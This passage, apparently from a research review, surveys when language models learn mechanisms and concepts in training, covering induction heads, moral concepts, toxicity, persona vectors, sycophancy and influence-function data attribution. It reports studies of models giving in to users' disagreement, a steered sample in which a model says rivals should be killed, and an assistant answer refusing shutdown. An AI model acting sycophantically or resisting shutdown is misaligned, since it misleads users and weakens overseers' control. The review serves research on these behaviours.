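The same mechanism forms after 18 times as many tokens in the last setup as in the first, but in about a seventh as many steps. Developers therefore can't assume that a mechanism will form after the same number of tokens or steps in training runs with different settings.

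Batch size and sequence length are training choices, so Aoyama and colleagues also tested the effect of the text itself by varying the proportion of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. Less repetition produced weaker induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair. Repetition had no clear effect on when the heads formed, but the researchers tried only a few proportions and could have missed a modest effect.

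They then trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled repetition more precisely. Induction heads were more likely to form when tokens repeated often, but how reliably the same token followed each repeated token mattered more. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one and the next token also repeated 90% of the time. They did not form when these percentages were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs.

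Text statistics predict whether induction heads form and how strong they become, while training settings predict when they form. A simple count of repeated pairs isn't enough to predict even whether they form.

### Concepts with common names that models learn late

Concepts that people use to judge writing are harder to count than repeated tokens. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 1,270 such concepts, including whether a joke ends with a surprise and whether a story's invented world is coherent. They used infini-gram to count how often each word and each adjacent pair of words in a concept's name occurs in Dolma, then averaged the logarithms of the counts.

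This measure of frequency did not predict when models acquired the concepts. The correlation would be negative if models acquired concepts with common names earlier, but it was +0.033 (confidence interval −0.022 to +0.088). For example, the name "active voice" is very common, but models acquired the concept late. A second test, of 37 concepts that some models could apply when given only the name, also showed no clear link with frequency.

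Here, a "late" concept is one that only stronger models handle well, not one that a model learns late in training. Spangher and colleagues compared 14 finished models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, ranked by their performance on 240 simple judgements that a computer program can check. They scored how well each model handled each concept and fitted an S-shaped curve to each concept's scores. The midpoint of the curve is the concept's onset.

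The difference between onset and training time limits what the result shows about forecasting, but it probably doesn't explain why frequency had no effect. Frequency helps predict which facts a finished model knows, and Gu and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally know more obscure facts. If abstract concepts worked like facts, comparing weak and strong models should also have revealed an effect of frequency.

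However, the onsets are imprecise because scores for 884 of the 1,270 concepts were still rising at the most capable model. The midpoints for those concepts are partly guesses about what stronger models would do. For example, the estimated onset for "provide context and continuity" is beyond the capability of all 14 models. Random errors in these estimates push a correlation towards zero.

The frequency of a concept's name is also a crude measure of exposure to the concept, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. Most uses of "active" and "voice" have nothing to do with grammar, and an editor can rewrite a sentence in the active voice without mentioning either word. Dolma is also only a substitute for the models' training data, which the researchers could not search. Their result is good evidence that developers can't forecast abstract concepts by counting names, but they did not test whether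 counting passages that demonstrate a concept would work better.

How well a model learns a concept may also depend on what else it is learning. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 500 concrete concepts such as "dog" and 500 abstract ones such as "love", then continued training existing models on statements about them (*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*). The models learned some concepts much better than others under the same training regime.

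In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on each concept alongside 100 others. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.76 when the other concepts were the least similar ones, and 0.58 when they were the most similar. Learning which concepts are types of others also improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 64%. A forecast based only on each concept's frequency would miss both effects because it treats concepts as independent.

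### When concepts form inside the model

So far, the dates for when models learn skills and concepts have mostly come from tests that researchers chose in advance. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead searched the activations of two Pythia models for whatever concepts had formed. It used a crosscoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only a small share of the text. One feature, for example, responds to the names of magazines. The crosscoder analyses activations from 32 checkpoints together and estimates how strongly each feature is present at each checkpoint, which gives every feature a learning curve.

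Most features began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In the larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features that depend on the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model. The more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explained about a tenth of the variation in timing. They did not compare when features formed with how often each concept appears in the training text, although Pythia's public data would allow it.

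Most features linked to induction also appeared after step 10,000, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the first induction heads in Pythia at about step 390. The two studies probably measure different things. A head that can copy arbitrary tokens may form early, while the more than 800 induction features that Ge and colleagues identified take much longer to develop.

Features can also become more abstract as training continues. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) describes features in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that first respond to one token and later to a group of words with related meanings. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar progression, from an early feature that detects the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", to later features that respond to categories such as nouns formed from verbs. This development continued after the model's accuracy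 had levelled off, so researchers could not have detected it from test scores alone.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure when training acts most strongly on a concept. They used linear probes to find the directions in a model's activations that encode a concept, such as a word's part of speech. They then calculated how sensitive the model's surprisal was to changes along those directions, and subtracted the same measure for a control task with random labels. They call the difference Concept Energy.

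Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, ranging from word frequency to types of named things, in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Whether this could give developers an early warning depends on which point on the curve they use. The highest peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for only 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one, and the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came first for only 4 in each. The researchers plotted the curves separately for each layer of the model, and about 45% of them had more than one peak, so in many cases there may be no single moment at which a model learns a concept.

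Different measurements give different learning times even for one grammatical rule. Wang and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is", in the smaller model. The probe improved fastest at about step 300, and Concept Energy first peaked at about step 360. The model's performance on a test of choosing grammatical sentences improved fastest at about step 1,400.

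## When do harm-related concepts and tendencies appear in training?

Language models learn to distinguish moral from immoral acts and to write convincing villains within roughly the first 1% of pretraining. Neither ability means that a model will treat its users badly. Sycophancy, the harmful tendency that researchers have tracked most closely, appears at very different points in different models. Researchers have measured when each of these appears, but have rarely compared the timing with counts from the training text.

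### Moral concepts form early

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* derived directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from about 200 short scenarios per theme, plus a control set in which someone merely breaks a social convention. The researchers averaged a model's activations over one theme's scenarios and subtracted the average for the others. They then checked whether the direction also picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with that theme.

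In all seven base models, directions in the model's activations separated posts about each of the five themes from baseline posts. In the weakest cases, a post about the theme scored higher than a baseline post only a little more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Authority was generally the easiest theme to separate and loyalty the hardest. Adding a direction to a model's activations also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, nearly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 cases across base models and assistants.

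The base models already had these directions, and post-training changed them. For example, it made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and all five themes harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. But the study looked only at finished base models and finished assistants, so it can't show when the directions formed during pretraining. The models' developers also haven't released the pretraining text.

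Reblitz-Richardson used saved OLMo-2 checkpoints, which can show when in training a concept appears. The probe for context-dependent morality might have relied on words such as "protect" and "humiliate", so Reblitz-Richardson added a stricter test. The 200 sentence pairs are of four kinds, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles make the act wrong. The stricter test trains a new probe on three kinds and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost none of its deciding words with the others. On the finished one-billion-parameter model, the new probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words.

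Most of this ability appeared between steps 2,000 and 9,000 (about 4 to 19 billion tokens), and accuracy then levelled off at about 82%. Full training used about 2.2 trillion tokens, so the model could recognise some context-dependent wrongdoing after less than 1% of its training.

Reblitz-Richardson found that the order in which four distinctions emerged matched how well a classifier could separate the test sentences using individual words alone. The study made no corpus counts.

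| Distinction | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe first succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 80% | 2,000 |
| Morality that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 59% | 6,000 |

This is a property of the test, so it can't show how much moral text a model needs. In a small fine-tuning experiment that addressed this question more directly, Reblitz-Richardson trained the step-1,000 checkpoint further on fables, on half a million tokens of explicit moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin as a control. The probe for morally loaded words reached 74% or 75% in every case, so the moral statements helped it no more than Darwin's writing did. They also left the model's representations slightly easier to disrupt with random noise. The experiment was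 brief, but it suggests that counting sentences that state moral rules would be a poor way to predict when a model learns moral distinctions.

In Olmo 3, post-training seems to build most of the refusal mechanism, using moral concepts the model already has from pretraining. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) followed the model through 25 stages of pretraining and post-training. The directions that encode moral content had almost reached their final pretraining form by late pretraining, and post-training then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The direction that controls refusal in the finished assistant had only a faint precursor during pretraining. The precursor's cosine similarity to the final direction was about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, and it did not rise over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints measured.

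### Adding toxic text on purpose

Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether it causes a harm-related concept to form. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic language, which developers commonly filter out of pretraining data. They suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text forms a poor concept of toxicity, and that this makes its toxic output harder to suppress later.

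Their reasoning starts from the idea that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity will also make it more formal. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature $i$ by its greatest overlap with any other feature:

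$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j|$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Three features spread evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart, those two each have an entanglement of 0.94, and the third can be almost at right angles to both, with an entanglement of 0.17.

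Li and colleagues trained a tiny Transformer with four-dimensional activations on 12 features, so some features had to overlap. The features were sequences of symbols from three artificial sources, and the researchers varied the amount of data from one source. When that amount was small, the source's features were more entangled than the rest. As it increased, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. Rare features apparently have to share directions with common ones.

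They then tested the idea on OLMo models with one billion parameters. They trained each model on the same amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens from the filtered web corpus C4, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements. Linear probes for toxicity were also more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. The model with 25% also had more attention heads that separated toxic from harmless text very well. This difference was more useful because the method used to suppress toxicity steers the model through such heads, shifting the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity as the model generates text.

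The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and data with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for what the models wrote, and prediction loss measures how badly they predict ordinary web text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction loss, no 4chan | Prediction loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
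| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then left it less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan text produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model, with much less damage to its predictions. Strong steering did more damage to the 10% model. With more than 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

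A developer who removes toxic text should therefore expect a base model that is less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxicity and harder to correct afterwards. The size of this last effect depends on the correction method, since 4chan text improved the result of ordinary fine-tuning by less than two points. The argument for keeping toxic text applies only to things a model needs to recognise in order to avoid. It doesn't justify keeping instructions for making a nerve agent, because the goal there is for the model not to know them.

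This is the best causal evidence that the amount of relevant text affects how well a model represents a harm-related concept. Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so the experiment doesn't show whether more toxic text makes the concept form earlier. The number of toxic posts and their share of the data also rose together, so the experiment can't separate the count rule from the share rule. 4chan also differs from C4 in its slang and conversational style, which may have contributed to the results.

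### Character traits

Pretraining text contains many villains, flatterers and comedians, and a model has to represent their traits to predict what they will say. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when Olmo 3 7B came to represent evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they calculated a persona vector, a direction in the activations that separates text showing the trait from text showing its opposite.

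Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave the model text to continue. One prompt described a man called Alex who wants to make people suffer, and another described a kind Alex. Both prompts ended with the start of a sentence about what Alex would do if he found his neighbour's wallet full of cash. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that, by these scores, were coherent and matched the intended character. They averaged the activations over the evil continuations and subtracted the average for the kind ones.

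To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model continued new, neutral prompts, and measured how much the trait score rose. One prompt was about how Alex would deal with business competitors. After 21 billion tokens of training, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Random vectors of the same size and vectors calculated after shuffling the labels had almost no effect.

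Working vectors appeared by about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. The traits may have formed earlier, because the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text in character. The vectors kept changing afterwards. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training made the traits harder to bring out but did not remove their directions. Impoliteness weakened during training on example answers, and evil and sycophancy during training on preferences.

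In Apertus 8B, vectors for evil extracted before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector extracted early in training will help monitor or control the released model. The first public Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, too late to confirm the very early date for Olmo 3.

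Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits emerge in order of how common and how simple they are in pretraining text. Evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, which they attribute to its being simple and widespread online, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they steered Olmo 3 towards humour with a smaller push than they used for the other traits, and at a different layer. Humour was also easier to bring out in Apertus. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't count examples of either trait, and nobody has tested it against the data.

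A persona vector also shows only that a model can portray a trait, so predicting how it treats users requires tests of its behaviour.

### When models start giving in to users

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, each of which leads from a base model to one released model. They used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

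Models often change their answers even without pressure. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the chance that it would do so after a neutral remark was 46%. Huang and Cai therefore measured the additional effect of disagreement:

$$S=P(\text{change}\mid\text{user disagrees})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{neutral remark})$$

The score averages this over both starting answers and all the accounts. A score of 0.24 means that disagreement makes the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. Both starting answers count equally, so the score includes cases in which the user's disagreement leads the model to correct a mistake.

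In Olmo 3 7B, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. The model became more likely to give in to a user who disagreed (from about 70% to 91%) and less likely to change its answer after a neutral remark (from 46% to about 32%). The second change accounts for around two fifths of the increase in the score.

Another test suggests that the model didn't become more deferential in general. When the user gave an opinion in the first message, Olmo 3 followed it about as much before mid-training as after. Perhaps the instruction data mainly taught the model how a conversation works, including that a later message can be a reason to revise an earlier answer.

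The pattern differed in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave in to users at its first public checkpoint, and its scores showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Apertus 8B's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. It then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during training on example answers and reached 0.30 in the released model.

The simplest explanation of Olmo 3's sudden rise doesn't easily fit Apertus, whose pretraining data also included instruction-style text. Apertus may have had too little of this text, or its examples may have differed in how often the assistant gave way. Huang and Cai didn't measure either. They also point out that the data, training objective, length of training and model size often change together, so the cause can't be identified from their dates.

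### Is preference training to blame?

Huang and Cai's results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, although many researchers attribute sycophancy to it because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In most of the lineages, the model already gave in to users before post-training began. Across 29 lineages, the score typically changed by only 0.11, in either direction, from base model to released model. The scores of two assistants built from the same Olmo 3 7B base moved in opposite directions.

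*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from three published tests of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The results for Olmo 3 7B also show how much the timing depends on the test.

| Sycophantic responses | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Released model |
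|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

Training on example answers made Olmo 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, but much more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear when giving advice. Agreement with stated opinions rose most in the final stage, which rewards the model for answers that can be checked automatically. The figures for base models are the least certain, because these models often write malformed replies that are hard to score.

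Whether base models give up correct answers depends on how they are tested. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints from five lineages. According to Huang and Cai's summary, the base models it could measure rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user merely questioned them, while post-trained models did. Yang and colleagues instead used increasingly forceful objections. Naming a single point in training when sycophancy appears would hide these differences.

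### Post-training decides which questions are weak points

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions, so Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure affected each model on each question. They then tested how well the pattern of these effects in an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model, after accounting for how the checkpoint answered without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the released model's pattern perfectly.

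In Olmo 3 7B, K2-Horizon 3.7B and Apertus 8B, no pretraining checkpoint scored above 0.15, even when the model already gave in often. Scores rose sharply in post-training. The two Olmo 3 7B assistants scored 0.53 and 0.89 after training on example answers, and above 0.9 after preference training. Preference training may therefore have little effect on a model's average sycophancy while largely determining where it is vulnerable.

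Models with the same base can end up with very different weak points. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. Some Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without first training on example answers, were exceptions. Their final patterns were much more predictable from their base model, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94.

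Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. The model's own checkpoint from after preference training identified 90% of them, while a related model with the same base identified 50%, and random guessing would find 20%. Statistics of the pretraining text might help forecast a model's average sycophancy, but they are unlikely to show which questions will expose it, and so which ones to test before a release.

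### Has anyone counted sycophancy in the training data?

None of these studies counts how many sycophantic exchanges a model had read by the time it began to give in to users. Yang and colleagues come closest by scoring samples of training data from each stage. They found a direction in each finished model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's stated opinion from disagreeing. They then ran training examples through the model and measured how far the activations pointed in that direction, relative to the average for all the sampled training data.

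Pretraining text scored below average for sycophancy in all three models. Preference data scored higher than example answers in Olmo 3, lower in Tülu 3, and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all sets of example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that models encounter most of their sycophantic training examples when they train on example answers.

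The scores may partly reflect something other than sycophancy. The highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", as well as named characters, while drier, factual text scored low. Pushing Olmo 3 along its direction barely increased sycophancy in open-ended answers, although pushing it the other way reduced it. In all three model families, preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than rejected ones, so preference training rewards whatever the direction measures.

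Even if the scores measured sycophancy perfectly, they would cover only whole stages of training. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a model becomes sycophantic sooner when its data scores higher, or train a model without the high-scoring datasets. The evidence on evil, humour and moral judgement is even weaker, because the studies of when these appear include no counts of the training text. Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are public, so researchers could at least count how often the assistant gives in to the user in the instruction data added just before the model's sycophancy rose sharply.

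## Can data attribution show which documents produced a concept?

Some sycophantic exchanges in Olmo 3's instruction data probably change the model much more than others, but a count, even a perfect one, weights them all equally. Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular behaviour. It could also find documents that nobody would have thought to count, such as ones that teach a concept without mentioning it.

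### What would the model do without this document?

The ideal way to measure a document's contribution is to train the model again without it and see what changes. Doing this for each of the 365 million passages in the web corpus C4 would take 365 million training runs. The results would also be noisy, because repeated training runs differ by chance.

Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If there are $n$ training documents, each one contributes $1/n$ of the average loss that training tries to reduce. For a language model, the loss on a text is its surprisal. Instead of deleting a document, one calculates how the model would respond if that document's weight shrank very slightly, then scales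 the result up to the full $1/n$. The influence of document $z$ on a query $q$ is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The query $q$ might be the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the rate at which the loss on document $z$ changes as each model parameter increases. If the gradients for $z$ and $q$ point in similar directions, a small parameter change that helps the model predict one also helps it predict the other. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, gives less weight to directions in which changing the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A positive score means that training on the document lowered the loss on the query, and removing the document would raise that loss by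 about $I/n$.

A toy model has one parameter, $p$, the probability that it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". Eight of its ten training documents say "Canberra" and two say "Sydney", so training sets $p$ to 0.8. With natural logarithms, the gradient is $-1/p=-1.25$ for a document that says "Canberra" and $1/(1-p)=5$ for one that says "Sydney". The Hessian is 6.25.

| Document removed | Influence on "Canberra" | Estimated $p$ without it | Actual $p$ after retraining |
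|---|---|---|---|
| One that says "Canberra" | $(-1.25)(-1.25)/6.25=0.25$ | 0.78 | 0.778 |
| One that says "Sydney" | $(-1.25)(5)/6.25=-1$ | 0.88 | 0.889 |

The estimates are close to the true values. A "Sydney" document pushes the model in the opposite direction from a "Canberra" one, and its influence is four times as large because the model assigns it a lower probability. A count of documents about Australia's capital would treat the two as equal.

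### Why the scores are expensive and approximate

In this example the Hessian is one number. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it is a table with 64 billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. The methods that need the least compute leave it out and compare gradients directly. Others estimate it from correlations between gradients, or break it into much smaller tables for each layer, as the K-FAC method does.

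Gradient-based attribution also requires a separate gradient for every training document. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, and the gradients for C4 still took up 87 terabytes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a substitute that needs fewer computing resources, which retrieves the training text whose internal representations most resemble those of the model's output. This finds similar text but doesn't estimate how the model would have behaved without that text in its training data.

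The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. In practice, training usually stops before that point, and the loss is flat in many directions, so $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant to the Hessian. Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that this fix changes what the score measures. The score then estimates roughly how the model would change if the document had less weight and the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions. This may differ from the result of training without the document.

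In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. This seriously limits the method's use for forecasting, because the appearance of a mechanism such as an induction head is the kind of event we want to predict.

Influence functions can still find connections that a keyword count would miss. Grosse and colleagues used them to study an answer in which an assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to go on existing. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal doesn't want its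 crew to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text, so they may have missed more influential passages.

### Passages that state a fact are often not the most influential

Chang and colleagues tested attribution on facts, where it is fairly clear which documents ought to matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they used their method, TrackStar, to find the ten most influential passages in the whole corpus, and compared these with the top ten from BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. To measure a passage's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one extra step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

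| | TrackStar | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for which at least one of the ten passages states the fact | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the correct answer | 2.11 points | 0.83 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer over two and a half times as much. Many of TrackStar's passages support a good guess. For a question about where the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about someone else called Alemayehu. The name is a clue that the answer is Addis Ababa, even if the model has learned nothing about this man.

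The extra-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients and the test then moves the model along those same gradients. The test also measures a passage's effect on a finished model, which may differ from its effect earlier in training. When a fact appeared more than 10,000 times, fewer of the passages TrackStar chose stated it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so the relevant passages had little further effect on it by the end of training. Scores computed from the last checkpoint could therefore be low for the documents from which the model learned a common fact.

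The mismatch shrank with larger models and longer training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites the mismatch as a reason to measure a document's influence on the whole model instead of on one question at a time.

Retraining is a more direct test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a filtered copy. For each fact the first model had learned, the filter removed every sentence naming both of its terms, as well as sentences naming just one if that term was fairly rare. On facts whose terms originally appeared together at least ten times, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

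This small change is the net result of larger losses and gains. The filtered model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the full model knew, but judging by its overall score, it gained about 160 others. Filtering removed some of the wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. For instance, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training data, the model could become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

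Even so, the model got most of the facts right after the filter removed nearly all the sentences that could have stated them. The filter may have missed some aliases, and the model can guess some answers from other clues. A co-occurrence count may therefore predict what a model knows partly because the training data also contains many such clues about well-documented subjects.

Sindlinger and colleagues then used K-FAC to find the ten most influential sentences for facts that only the full model had learned. Of these sentences, 19% named both terms and 66% named only one. This could reflect how models learn, since every mention of France makes "France" a more likely answer. It is also partly a side effect of the scoring, which gives very short texts a lot of weight. About a fifth of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

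The same study covered grammar, where the indirect evidence was easier to interpret. Sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" helped a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Counting only sentences with "himself" or "herself" would miss this evidence.

### Part of the problem is how documents are scored

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that standard methods work worse when many documents state the same fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for a relative of K-FAC.

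The evidence in each document sat in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document drowned it out. The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}},$$

where $L_{\text{odds}}=-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is an alternative loss based on the odds of the token. Once the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor $1-p$ cuts its gradient to a hundredth. The tokens that state a fact the model has learned well then barely register.

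Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setup with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With TRAK, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%, so the documents ranked highest under the new loss mattered much more to the model's accuracy.

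Some of the mismatch between the documents that influence a model and those that state a fact may therefore come from the scoring methods. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the mismatch would remain in pretraining. They suggest that older attribution methods are least reliable for frequent concepts, where counts give the best predictions.

### A document's influence changes during training

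All these scores come from a fully trained model, as if each document's effect were fixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that a document's effect changes as the model learns and can reverse.

In one example, a small network learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

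While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helps it with the sparrow, because the two share the features of animals. It also makes the pine harder to learn. When the network begins to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog starts to hurt performance on the sparrow, because what the network is now learning about mammals is often wrong for birds. Training on the dog still helps with the cat at this stage, but starts to hurt when the network begins to tell dogs from cats.

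Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training the network without the dog. They also removed the dog for 100 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's learning of the cat most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. For the sparrow, the most important period came earlier.

Influence was also strongest when the network was starting to learn a new distinction. To explain this, Lee and colleagues use a version of influence that needs no Hessian. They sample many slightly different settings of the model's parameters and measure whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, more training on one example helps with the other. During a transition, the samples are split between an old solution, $U$, and a new one, $V$. The split adds a term to the influence of example $i$ on example $j$:

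$$\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

Here $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the shares of samples in each solution, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in solution $U$. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on both examples by 2. The extra term is 0.04 when 1% of the samples have moved to the new solution, 0.36 when 10% have, and 1 when half have. It then shrinks as the remaining samples move.

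Similar changes occurred in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere with each other. Influence between repeated patterns, which induction heads copy, started to grow at about step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then declined.

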